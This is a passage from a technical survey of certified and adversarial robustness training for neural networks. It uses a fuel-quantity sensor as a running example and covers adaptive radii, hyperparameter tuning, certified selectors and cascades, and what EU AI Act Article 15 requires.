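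Neither loss is a proven bound, so all certificates come from a verifier that checks the finished network. The network loses less clean accuracy this way, but certifying it takes more computing time. For the original MTL-IBP network at ε = 2/255, a fast check certified 51.35% of test images, and slower, exact verification certified 63.24%. At ε = 8/255, exact verification added little, raising the share from 34.64% to 35.44%.

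### A separate radius for each example

Targeted training either applies the full perturbation set to an example or omits the robust loss. *Adaptive Certified Training* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2023) instead gives each example its own perturbation size. During training, a search finds the largest radius, up to a fixed maximum, at which IBP can still certify the correct prediction. The robust loss uses that radius, and lowering the loss makes the radius grow. A misclassified example has a radius of zero, so its robust loss is the standard loss.

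Suppose the small network accepts an input if its output is above 0.85. For inputs within r of 0.5, IBP gives a lower bound of 1 − 3r on the output, so the certificate holds up to r = 0.05. Ordinary IBP training would require a radius of 0.1, where the bound is only 0.7. Adaptive training starts at 0.05 and increases the radius from there.

The full loss is again a weighted sum of a standard and a robust part. Nurlanov and colleagues varied the weight to compare networks with equal clean accuracy. At 75% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, the average certified radius was 18% of the maximum, compared with 9% for IBP with a shared radius. An average of 18% is still low, and many images could have no certificate.

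A newer experiment supports using smaller perturbations for difficult examples. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, tested this on CIFAR-10 training images that the network classified correctly but misclassified after an attack with a tenth of the usual perturbation. Training on weaker perturbations of these images barely affected the network's final robustness, and it improved clean accuracy when the perturbation size was well chosen. Weakening the perturbations of the other images made the network much less robust. The complete method, which also includes a new regularisation term, raised accuracy under a strong set of attacks from 46.74% to 47.94%. It raised clean accuracy from 82.92% to 83.69%, which leaves most of the loss from robust training in place.

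These methods give the least protection to examples that are hard for the network, regardless of how dangerous an error would be. A developer could correct for this by setting the maximum radius according to the harm an error would cause. The fuel sensor might have to withstand 1% noise at high quantities and 0.3% at low ones. The radius would then be the largest noise at which the estimate stays within a tolerance.

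### Tuning and the Pareto front

Comparisons between training methods can overstate how much accuracy a network must lose to become robust if researchers tune the settings poorly. Kaulen and colleagues therefore searched for the best trade-offs that each method could reach. Earlier studies usually reported one network per method, which makes it hard to tell whether a method is better or just trades robustness for accuracy.

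Their search treats clean and certified accuracy as two separate goals. After each trial, a statistical model predicts both for untried settings, and the program picks the settings expected to improve the front most. It measures the front by the area of all accuracy combinations that at least one network matches or exceeds. Suppose this area is measured from 60% clean and 40% certified accuracy, and the search has found two networks, one with 80% clean and 60% certified accuracy and the other with 70% and 65%. The area is then 450 units. A new network with 75% and 64% would add 20 units, while one with 81% and 50% would add only 10, even though it would have the highest clean accuracy so far.

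For each method and benchmark, Kaulen and colleagues ran 100 trials from each of three random starts and combined the results. The table compares networks from their fronts with the ones in CTBench, which came from a grid search that mostly favoured certified accuracy. CROWN-IBP is a variant of IBP that bounds the network's final output more tightly.

| ε | Method | Clean, Mao and colleagues | Certified | Clean, Kaulen and colleagues | Certified |
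|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | IBP | 67.49% | 55.99% | 69.18% | 55.99% |
| 2/255 | CROWN-IBP | 67.60% | 57.11% | 76.33% | 60.94% |
| 2/255 | SABR | 77.86% | 63.61% | 80.15% | 64.44% |
| 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 64.41% | 79.87% | 64.54% |
| 8/255 | IBP | 48.51% | 35.28% | 50.98% | 35.35% |
| 8/255 | CROWN-IBP | 48.25% | 32.59% | 52.47% | 34.41% |
| 8/255 | SABR | 52.71% | 35.34% | 56.06% | 34.26% |
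| 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 54.28% | 35.41% | 54.18% | 35.27% |

CROWN-IBP improved the most, but tuning does not explain all of its gain. Mao and colleagues used a faster version of its loss, which generally performed worse in the later study. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained networks with different random seeds, the standard deviation reached 0.5 points, so the small differences for MTL-IBP at ε = 8/255 mean little.

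Better tuning also narrows the gap between old and new methods. At ε = 8/255, MTL-IBP's published clean accuracy was 4.4 points higher than IBP's, with similar certified accuracy. The retuned IBP network, at 52.59%, is 1.6 points below MTL-IBP in the table. Networks from all four methods were on the combined front at this radius, which suggests that certified training has made little progress against larger perturbations. The newer methods do have an advantage at ε = 2/255, where only SABR and MTL-IBP were on the combined front.

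τ mattered most for SABR and α for MTL-IBP, though the size of the training perturbation and the strength of the attack often had a large effect too. In a separate test, Kaulen and colleagues tried 20 values of α and kept the other settings at the values MTL-IBP's developers had chosen. The full search gave similar fronts and did slightly better in places at ε = 2/255. Changing one weight can therefore cover much of the trade-off, but only if the other settings are already good.

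The search may have missed some good networks because it evaluated candidates with a fast check. Among the MTL-IBP networks on the front at ε = 2/255, the rankings by this check and by exact verification had a correlation of only 0.33. Tuning on the test set, however, inflated the results.

### One network for several noise levels

Another way to reduce the accuracy lost to robustness is to let the same network behave differently at different perturbation sizes. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (Hou and Liu, 2026) adds a small module that receives the expected perturbation size and rescales the network's internal values accordingly. Training draws a perturbation size at random for each example, with extra weight on zero. The module adds 4.6% to the number of parameters.

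The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy for an 18-layer network, measured with a 20-step PGD attack.

| Network | Clean | ε = 2/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 95.09% | 8.94% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial training at 2/255 | 91.11% | 79.28% | 28.68% |
| Adversarial training at 8/255 | 84.07% | 75.82% | 43.10% |
| Adjustable network, set to 0 | 93.85% | 74.50% | 11.68% |
| Adjustable network, set to 8/255 | 87.44% | 79.58% | 45.16% |

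Hou and Liu emphasise the results when the setting matches the attack, which are 93.85% clean accuracy and 45.16% accuracy at ε = 8/255, but no single setting achieves both. An operator who doesn't know the noise level and chooses 8/255 for safety loses 7.7 points of clean accuracy compared with standard training, which is still less than the 11 points lost with ordinary adversarial training. The method was also less reliable on harder images. On TinyImageNet, a larger adjustable network had an accuracy of 21.82% at ε = 8/255, compared with 39.61% for a network trained only at that level.

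### The remaining cost, and the fuel sensor

On CIFAR-10, the accuracy lost to robust training depends mainly on the size of the perturbation and on whether the developer needs a proof of robustness. The certified rows below use the networks with the highest clean accuracy among those Kaulen and colleagues list. The baseline for each is standard training of the same architecture, as reported in CTBench.

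| Requirement | Training | Standard clean accuracy | Robust clean accuracy | Points lost | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under attack, 2/255 | Adversarial | 91.27% | 88.67% | 2.6 | 72.41% |
| Certified, 2/255 | SABR | 91.27% | 81.96% | 9.3 | 64.11% |
| Under attack, 8/255 | Adversarial | 91.27% | 78.71% | 12.6 | 35.93% |
| Under attack, 8/255 | Adversarial, with self-training | 95.2% | 91.8% | 3.4 | 58.5% |
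| Certified, 8/255 | SABR | 91.27% | 56.06% | 35.2 | 34.26% |

When perturbations are small and no proof is needed, robust training lowers accuracy by less than three points, so a developer has little reason to leave part of the data unprotected. Even with better training, certifying robustness at ε = 8/255 lowers accuracy by 35 points, and the network has no certificate for about two-thirds of the images, so there is still a case for targeting in that setting.

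These figures can't predict how much accuracy the fuel sensor would lose to robust training. Its network has only 32 hidden units, whereas Raghunathan and colleagues base their explanation on networks large enough to fit even randomly labelled images. If a network is too small to represent any function that is both accurate and robust, more data won't remove the conflict. The sensor also has 20,000 labelled examples, which is a lot for such a small network. Unlabelled readings would be easy to record from an engine, but they may help less than unlabelled images did.

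Regression can also have a minimum error that classification avoids. A classifier may give the same answer throughout a perturbation set, but a fuel estimate has to change with the readings. Suppose true quantities of 0.70 and 0.74 can produce identical readings once noise is added. Any estimate from those readings must be wrong by at least 0.02 for one of them, a relative error of nearly 3%. As with weak features, neither more data nor better training could remove this error. Wong and colleagues did not calculate the minimum for their sensor, so it is unclear how much of the accuracy loss they measured was avoidable.

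Because the fuel sensor's network is small, a solver could verify it exactly, so its developers did not need certified training to obtain a proof. They could have used adversarial training on all the data and then computed the exact worst case for each test input. On CIFAR-10, the need for a provable network caused most of the accuracy loss at the larger radius, and a sensor trained this way might avoid much of that loss. Wong and colleagues did not test such a network. If its clean error stayed close to 6.6% and its worst-case error was low at every quantity, developers would not need to choose a target range.

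## When a guarantee limited to a range meets a safety specification

A developer who can't accept the accuracy lost to full robustness may still have to show that a partly protected network is safe to use. A safety specification states what the system has to do, precisely enough that a test or proof can settle whether it does. Wong and colleagues call their worst-case results performance specifications, but the results describe what the fuel sensor's network achieved. The study set no limit beforehand for the network to meet.

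### The parts of a specification

For a network that estimates a quantity, a complete requirement can take this form:

$$|f(x')-y|\le\Delta(y)\quad\text{for every }(x,y)\in S\text{ and every }x'\in B(x)$$

S is the set of inputs that the requirement covers, each with its true value y. B(x) is the perturbation set, and Δ(y) is the tolerance, the largest acceptable error, which may depend on y. The words "for every" matter as much as the numbers, because an average like the fuel sensor's can hide large errors on individual inputs.

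Such a requirement can be strict. *Robustness Verification* (Ducoffe, 2024) describes a research prototype for aircraft maintenance, a network that predicts 81 stress values from 216 load values. The inputs may change by 5%, and each output has a lower and an upper limit. A test point passes only if all 81 outputs stay within their limits under every permitted change. About 45% of the 1,000 test points failed.

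The 45% failure rate counts a point as a failure if any output fails there, so it can be high even when each output rarely fails. If the outputs failed independently and equally often, each would need to fail on only 0.74% of the points to produce that rate. The failures were actually uneven. Most outputs were robust without special training, and about 40% of the outputs caused problems. Ducoffe asks whether training could target those outputs, and reports that certified training of separate networks for five of them lowered the success rate of attacks by 5–10%. These developers chose their target by where the network was weak, whereas the fuel sensor's developers chose theirs by importance.

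### A tolerance set by contract

Someone also has to decide how much error is acceptable. Cheng (2019), in *Towards Robust Direct Perception Networks for Automated Driving*, takes the tolerance from the quality contract between a carmaker and its supplier, or from the uncertainty in the labels. His network finds the centre of the car's lane in a road image. When people labelled the same 1,280-pixel-wide image twice, their answers commonly differed by 10 pixels, so a tolerance below 10 pixels would require more precision than the labels have.

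Cheng builds the tolerance into the training loss. The error counts only as far as it exceeds Δ:

$$e(t)=\max\big(0,\ |t-y|-\Delta\big)$$

Here t is the output and y the label. With a label of 640 and a tolerance of 10 pixels, a prediction of 648 has no error and a prediction of 655 has an error of 5. Training minimises the average squared error, to which only predictions that violate the contract contribute.

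In the robust version, certified bounds limit the output to between l and u, and the loss is the square of the average of e(l) and e(u). If the bounds are 632 and 662, the lower one is within the tolerance and the upper one exceeds it by 12 pixels. The average excess is only 6 pixels, so this loss can understate the worst case, as the steering-angle loss can. But it reaches zero only if both bounds are within the tolerance, and then no permitted perturbation can make the output violate the requirement.

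The fuel sensor's robust loss has no tolerance, so it keeps penalizing examples whose worst-case error is already acceptable, which may waste some of a small network's capacity. A tolerance that varied along the output scale could also replace the sharp boundary at 0.6, so that low quantities would have a weak requirement instead of none. If the developers allowed a 10% error above 0.6 and 40% below it, an example with a true quantity of 0.30 and bounds of 0.22 and 0.40 would have zero loss, because any estimate from 0.18 to 0.42 would be acceptable. Cheng sets a separate tolerance for each output but doesn't vary it along the scale.

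Cheng's guarantee is unusual because it covers changes to an image's features, the values in one internal layer, rather than to its pixels. Each value can move by up to κ. Bounds that start at a late layer pass through less of the network, so they are tighter and easier to compute. He proves that if training reduces the loss to exactly zero, any image whose features lie within κ of a training image's features gets an output within Δ of that training image's label.

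However, the label describes the old image. If a new image has nearly the same features but shows a lane 40 pixels further left, the guarantee means the network's output will still be close to the old position. The proof shows that similar features give similar outputs, but the developer needs other evidence that images with similar features show lanes in similar places.

The three systems fill in the parts of a specification differently:

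| Part | Fuel sensor | Lane position | Aircraft stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs covered | Test points with true quantities from 0.6 to 1.0 | Training images | 1,000 test points |
| Perturbation | Up to 1% on one sensor, 0.1% on the other | Up to κ in each feature | Up to 5% of the input |
| Acceptable error | No limit set beforehand | Δ pixels from the label | A lower and an upper limit for each output |
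| Form of the requirement | Average of worst cases | Each image | Each point, with all 81 outputs inside their limits |

### Recognising the range in use

A guarantee for one range helps an operator only if the system can detect when the guarantee applies. For the fuel sensor, that depends on the true quantity, but while the engine runs, the controller has only the network's estimate.

Between 0.4 and 0.6, just below the protected range, the targeted network's worst-case errors average 20.91%. If noise caused the network to overestimate a true quantity of 0.55 by that much, the output would be 0.665, well inside the protected range. A controller that relied on the 10.69% figure for the upper range would then calculate that the true quantity was at least 0.60. Conversely, a true quantity of 0.65 underestimated by 11.97%, the average worst case for its band, would give an output of 0.572 and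 appear unprotected.

One remedy is for the controller to trust only estimates far enough above the 0.6 boundary and treat those closer to it as uncertain. The threshold depends on the largest possible overestimate below the range. If that were 20.91%, no true quantity under 0.6 could give an estimate above 0.726, and the controller could rely on the guarantee above that value. The published 20.91% is an average, so the real threshold would be higher.

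The developers could instead protect a wider range than they need. If training extended the protection downwards until no overestimate near the boundary exceeded 12%, the lowest true quantity that could be estimated as 0.6 would be about 0.54. A target range starting at 0.53 would then include every quantity that could be mistaken for a protected one. The wider range would probably reduce clean accuracy a little, but Wong and colleagues train and evaluate on the same boundary, so their results don't show by how much.

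### Ranges that the system can measure

The developer can avoid the problem by defining the range through the inputs. Suppose the robust loss applied whenever the fuel sensor's main input averaged above 0.70. Noise of up to 1% per reading can shift that average by at most 1%, so a measured average above 0.71 would prove that the noise-free average was above 0.70. The uncertain zone would be about 0.01 wide, compared with 0.126 for the range defined by the true quantity.

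Sensor readings are only a proxy for the high fuel quantities the developer wants to protect. Some of these quantities might occur with an average reading below 0.70 and so be left unprotected. The developer can count such cases in the recorded data and lower the threshold until few or none remain. The threshold should err on the low side, because protecting some low quantities by mistake only reduces accuracy, while a threshold set too high leaves some high quantities unprotected. Software could also check in operation whether a new image falls within the range of Cheng's guarantee, by computing the image's features and comparing them with stored ones.

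Some networks satisfy a rule about a measurable range by construction. *SMLE* (Francobaldi and Lombardi, 2025), short for safe machine learning via embedded overapproximation, trains networks to obey properties of the form "if the input is in this region, the output is in that one". A large network first turns the input into a list of internal values. Two much simpler functions of the input then set a lower and an upper limit for each value, and any value outside its limits is moved to the nearer limit. A final linear step turns the limited values into the output.

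To verify the property, a solver assumes that the internal values could be anything between their limits, so it can ignore the large network and examine only the simple parts. Suppose there is one internal value z, and the rule is that the fuel estimate must be at least 0.5 whenever the average reading m is at least 0.6. If the estimate equals z and the lower limit on z is m − 0.15, then at m = 0.6 the estimate could be as low as 0.45, which breaks the rule. Training then repairs the violation with the smallest possible change to the final step. The estimate becomes about 1.019z + 0.042, which is 0.5 at z = 0.45 and higher everywhere else in the range.

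The check is conservative and can force an unnecessary change, because the large network might never have produced a value as low as 0.45. Francobaldi and Lombardi report slightly lower accuracy than with methods that correct the training data and the finished network's predictions. The program attempts one repair after each training update and a full repair at the end. If the full repair succeeds within its limit on attempts, the property holds for every input in the region, including inputs unlike any in the training data; otherwise, there is no guarantee.

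Francobaldi and Lombardi exclude the kind of robustness that the fuel study measures, arguing that a guarantee about small changes around examples can't fully cover future inputs unless the distribution of those inputs is known. Their kind of rule does cover noisy readings. If the measured average is at least 0.6, the estimate is at least 0.5, whatever the noise in the measurement. The rule can prevent absurd estimates but doesn't guarantee that an estimate is close to the true quantity, so it would supplement a robust loss in the sensor rather than replace it. Francobaldi and Lombardi leave rounding errors in computer arithmetic to future work, so a network that satisfies the rule mathematically could still violate it slightly on an engine controller.

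### Certified selectors

A developer can also combine a robust network and an accurate one, with a selector that routes each input to one of them. *Certify or Predict* (Müller, Balunovic and Vechev, 2021) introduced one such architecture, ACE, which had 90.1% clean accuracy and 27.5% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255. Its clean accuracy was about eight points higher than the most accurate certified network's in the later comparison by Kaulen and colleagues, but its certified accuracy was less than half that network's.

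The combined prediction is

$$F(x)=s(x)\,F_{\text{robust}}(x)+\big(1-s(x)\big)\,F_{\text{accurate}}(x)$$

where the selector s(x) is 1 or 0. As Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *Robust and Accurate*, explain, a certificate for F needs two proofs. One shows that no permitted perturbation changes the selector's choice, and the other that none changes the robust network's prediction. Inputs that go to the accurate network get no certificate.

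Their own version, ACES, uses randomised smoothing for both the selector and the robust network. If the selector's choice withstands perturbations of length 0.8 and the robust network's prediction withstands 1.2, the combined certificate has the smaller radius, 0.8. When the selector makes no clear choice between the networks, ACES returns the class on which both agree, or no answer if they disagree. The selector measures how evenly the robust network spreads its probability over the classes and chooses that network when the spread is below a threshold. The table shows the effect of the threshold on ImageNet.

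| Threshold | Inputs sent to the robust network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy at length 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0% | 83.4% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 45.0% | 80.0% | 28.2% |
| 0.3 | 78.0% | 68.8% | 39.2% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 57.2% | 42.2% |

Compared with the robust network alone, ACES at a threshold of 0.1 keeps two-thirds of the certified accuracy and gains 22.8 points of clean accuracy. This works because the selector picks inputs on which the robust network is confident, which tend to be the ones it can certify. These may not be the inputs where an error would do the most harm. An easily recognised street sign might get a certificate while a pedestrian in poor light gets none. A developer could train the selector to pick dangerous cases instead, but the robust network would then have to handle more inputs that it can't certify.

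A cascade tries the robust networks in order and uses the first one that can certify its own prediction. Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022) prove in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* that a cascade can issue false certificates even when every network's own certificates are correct.

For example, suppose the input is a single number, x, that may move by up to 0.1. The first network changes its answer from blue to red at 0.5, and the second does so at 0.8. At x = 0.55, the input is too close to the first network's boundary for a certificate, so the cascade uses the second network, which certifies blue. At x = 0.62, the input is far enough from the first network's boundary for that network to certify red, so the cascade answers red. The two inputs are only 0.07 apart, so the cascade's certificate for blue at 0.55 was wrong. ACE avoids this error because it also requires a proof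 that the choice of network stays the same.

The flaw also appears in practice. Mangal and colleagues attacked published cascades for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and found damaging perturbations for up to 88% of the inputs that a cascade had classified correctly and certified. One cascade had a claimed certified accuracy of 97% but an accuracy of 11% under the attack. A cascade's accuracy under attack was almost always lower than the certified accuracy of its best single network.

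For the fuel sensor, a selector could combine the fully robust network with the targeted one. The fully robust network's worst-case errors average 13.46% between 0.4 and 0.6. If 13.46% were the maximum error, no true quantity below 0.6 could make this network output more than 0.681. The selector could therefore use the targeted network whenever the fully robust estimate exceeds 0.681 and keep the fully robust estimate otherwise. True quantities below 0.6 would then always get the fully robust network, those from 0.6 to about 0.76 could get either, and higher ones would get the more accurate targeted network.

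This design doesn't need a proof that the choice of network stays the same under noise, because the fuel requirement limits how far an estimate can be from the true quantity, and both networks can meet that limit even if their estimates differ. A classifier's certificate, by contrast, guarantees a constant prediction, which a switch between networks can break. The developers would have to replace the averages with upper bounds before using these thresholds, and the controller would need room for a second network of 32 units.

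### What a certificate tells an operator

A correct certificate can still mislead the person who relies on it. *Position* argues that certified robustness doesn't yet make a model secure. In operation, the certified radius guarantees only that no input within it gets a different prediction. That prediction may already be wrong, and an attacker may already have altered the input, since adversarial examples can have certificates too. Researchers often describe the radius as the distance to the nearest adversarial example, but that description relies on knowing the right answer, as they do on a test set.

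*Position* gives the example of a classifier that ignores its input and always favours the same class with a probability of 0.75. Under randomised smoothing with σ = 0.5, every input would get a certified radius of about 0.34, so the certificates would be useless to an operator. The paper concludes that the only reliable signal an operator can act on at present is a missing certificate, which indicates that a nearby input might get a different prediction.

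The paper also warns that certificates can weaken security. Someone who believes a model is provably safe may leave out other protections, even though limits on pixel changes rarely cover attacks such as rotating an image. Attackers who can see the certificates learn where not to search for adversarial examples. *Position* therefore recommends showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

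Much of this criticism concerns attackers and classifiers, and it applies less to the fuel study. Wong and colleagues measure the error against the true quantity, so a network that always gave the same estimate would do badly. But the warning about false confidence applies to any guarantee with a limited range. An engineer who reads that a sensor has a proven worst-case error of 10.69% may not notice that the proof doesn't cover values below 0.6.

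Other recent work deliberately drops the guarantee for each input. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) proposes an average-case certificate to avoid the computation of randomised smoothing, which can need 2,000 runs of the network for one input. The method approves a prediction if it passes a quick check, such as whether the network's confidence exceeds a threshold. An approval is false if a perturbation has changed the prediction. The method keeps the average rate of false approvals over future inputs below a chosen limit α.

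To set the threshold, the developer takes a sample of inputs like those expected in use. In one variant, the developer adds noise to each input, counts the false approvals and raises the threshold until few enough remain. Because perturbations could cause more false approvals in use, the limit on the sample has to be stricter than α. With α = 5%, noise of σ = 0.5 and perturbations of length 0.14, the limit is about 2.7%, which permits 26 false approvals in a sample of 1,000.

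Zargarbashi and colleagues compared the methods on ImageNet with these settings. The runs in the table are those needed for the certificate alone.

| Method | Guarantee | Inputs approved | Runs per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised smoothing | Each input | 70.06% | 1,950 |
| Cheap check alone | Average | 56.11% | 1 |
| Cheap check, then smoothing if it rejects | Average | 72.35% | 779 |

Unless the developer takes care, an average-case certificate can allow many false approvals inside a target range. The 5% limit covers all future inputs together, and Zargarbashi and colleagues state that it isn't guaranteed for any particular input, class or subgroup. If the target range held 5% of the inputs, every input in it could be falsely approved without breaking the limit. If it held 39%, roughly the fuel sensor's share, the false-approval rate inside the range could be almost 13%.

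Calibrating only on a sample from the target range should fix this. The developer would need to know which examples belong to the range only during calibration, so the method could work even if the system can't recognise the range in use. But nobody could tell in advance which inputs inside the range would fail, so the method suits only systems that can tolerate an occasional bad estimate.

### What the EU AI Act requires

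According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in these respects throughout their lifecycle. The Act sets no numerical level of robustness, but the Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. The instructions for use must state a system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it.

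Another paragraph of the article, in the Future of Life Institute's published copy, requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. Under the same paragraph, developers may achieve robustness through redundancy, which can include backup or fail-safe plans.

This wording seems to allow a restricted range, though it doesn't mention one. A developer could argue that the appropriate level of robustness is lower where errors do little harm. The demand for as much resilience as possible counts against this argument, particularly if full robustness would reduce accuracy only slightly. The paragraph on redundancy suggests a better justification, because it treats robustness as a property of the whole system. A network that is less robust at low quantities could still be part of a robust system if a second sensor or a simpler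 model took over at those quantities.

The documentation could still hide a range where the model is weak. According to the appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, the technical documentation also has to describe the metrics that developers use to measure accuracy. A developer could correctly declare the targeted fuel sensor's overall clean error of 6.53% without telling readers how noise affects estimates below 0.6.

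These requirements don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* gives the new deadlines for high-risk systems as 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses in Annex III of the Act and 2 August 2028 for the regulated products in Annex I.

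The Act leaves most requirements for vehicles to separate legislation, so Article 15 probably wouldn't apply to the fuel sensor directly. The car industry has its own standards, including ISO 21448 on hazards from systems that work as designed and ISO/PAS 8800 on AI in road vehicles. ISO/IEC 24029-2 covers formal methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks. In aviation, Ducoffe links robustness checks to ARP6983, a standard for developing machine-learning systems, and to a project on formal methods by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency and Collins Aerospace. An argument that satisfied Article 15 would not by itself show that a restricted range met any of these standards.

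### Conditions for accepting a restricted range

The five conditions below combine ideas from the work described so far and are not an established standard. They concern errors outside the range, the range's boundary, the form of the guarantee, possible attackers and the evidence about unprotected inputs.

Errors outside the range have to be harmless, or something else has to handle them. For the fuel sensor, whether they are harmless depends on if the engine only logs the estimate or also uses it to set the next injection. High quantities matter more, so it makes sense to protect them first, but errors at low quantities may still be harmful. A backup estimate from the fully robust network could handle those errors, as could a limit on how far one estimate can change the injection.

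The system also needs a boundary that it can recognise despite the noise, and it cannot do this with the sensor's present boundary. Defining the range by the sensor readings, extending the protection below 0.6, or adding a second network would each be a modest change to the existing method.

The guarantee has to take the form the specification requires. The fuel sensor's published average can't show that every estimate stays within a tolerance, but the developers could check the solver's result for each test input against that tolerance. About 390 of the 1,000 test points are in the target range. If all of them passed, and if they were a random sample of the conditions in which the engine runs, then with 95% confidence, at most about 0.8% of future high-range inputs could fail. This bound would still assume noise of no more than 1% and 0.1%.

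No adversary should be able to move inputs out of the protected range or choose inputs that were never in it. Targeted language-model defences meet this condition poorly, because anyone can reword a harmful request. The fuel sensor meets it better, since Wong and colleagues expect that it may never be attacked. However, an owner could tamper with the sensors to get more power from the engine, or a remote attacker could alter the readings. Either could change the readings by more than the assumed noise, and the guarantee would then fail even inside the range.

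Finally, the developer has to measure what happens outside the range and report it in the same terms as the results inside. Wong and colleagues do this well by publishing results for every band. Also reporting the largest error in each band would make the results more useful, because a 40% error in the low range might be tolerable but a 300% error dangerous.

On the published evidence, the fuel sensor clearly meets only the condition about measuring behaviour outside the range, though it probably also meets the one about attackers. The boundary and the form of the guarantee need further work on the network and its test results. Robust training cannot show whether low-range errors are harmless, because that depends on the engine.
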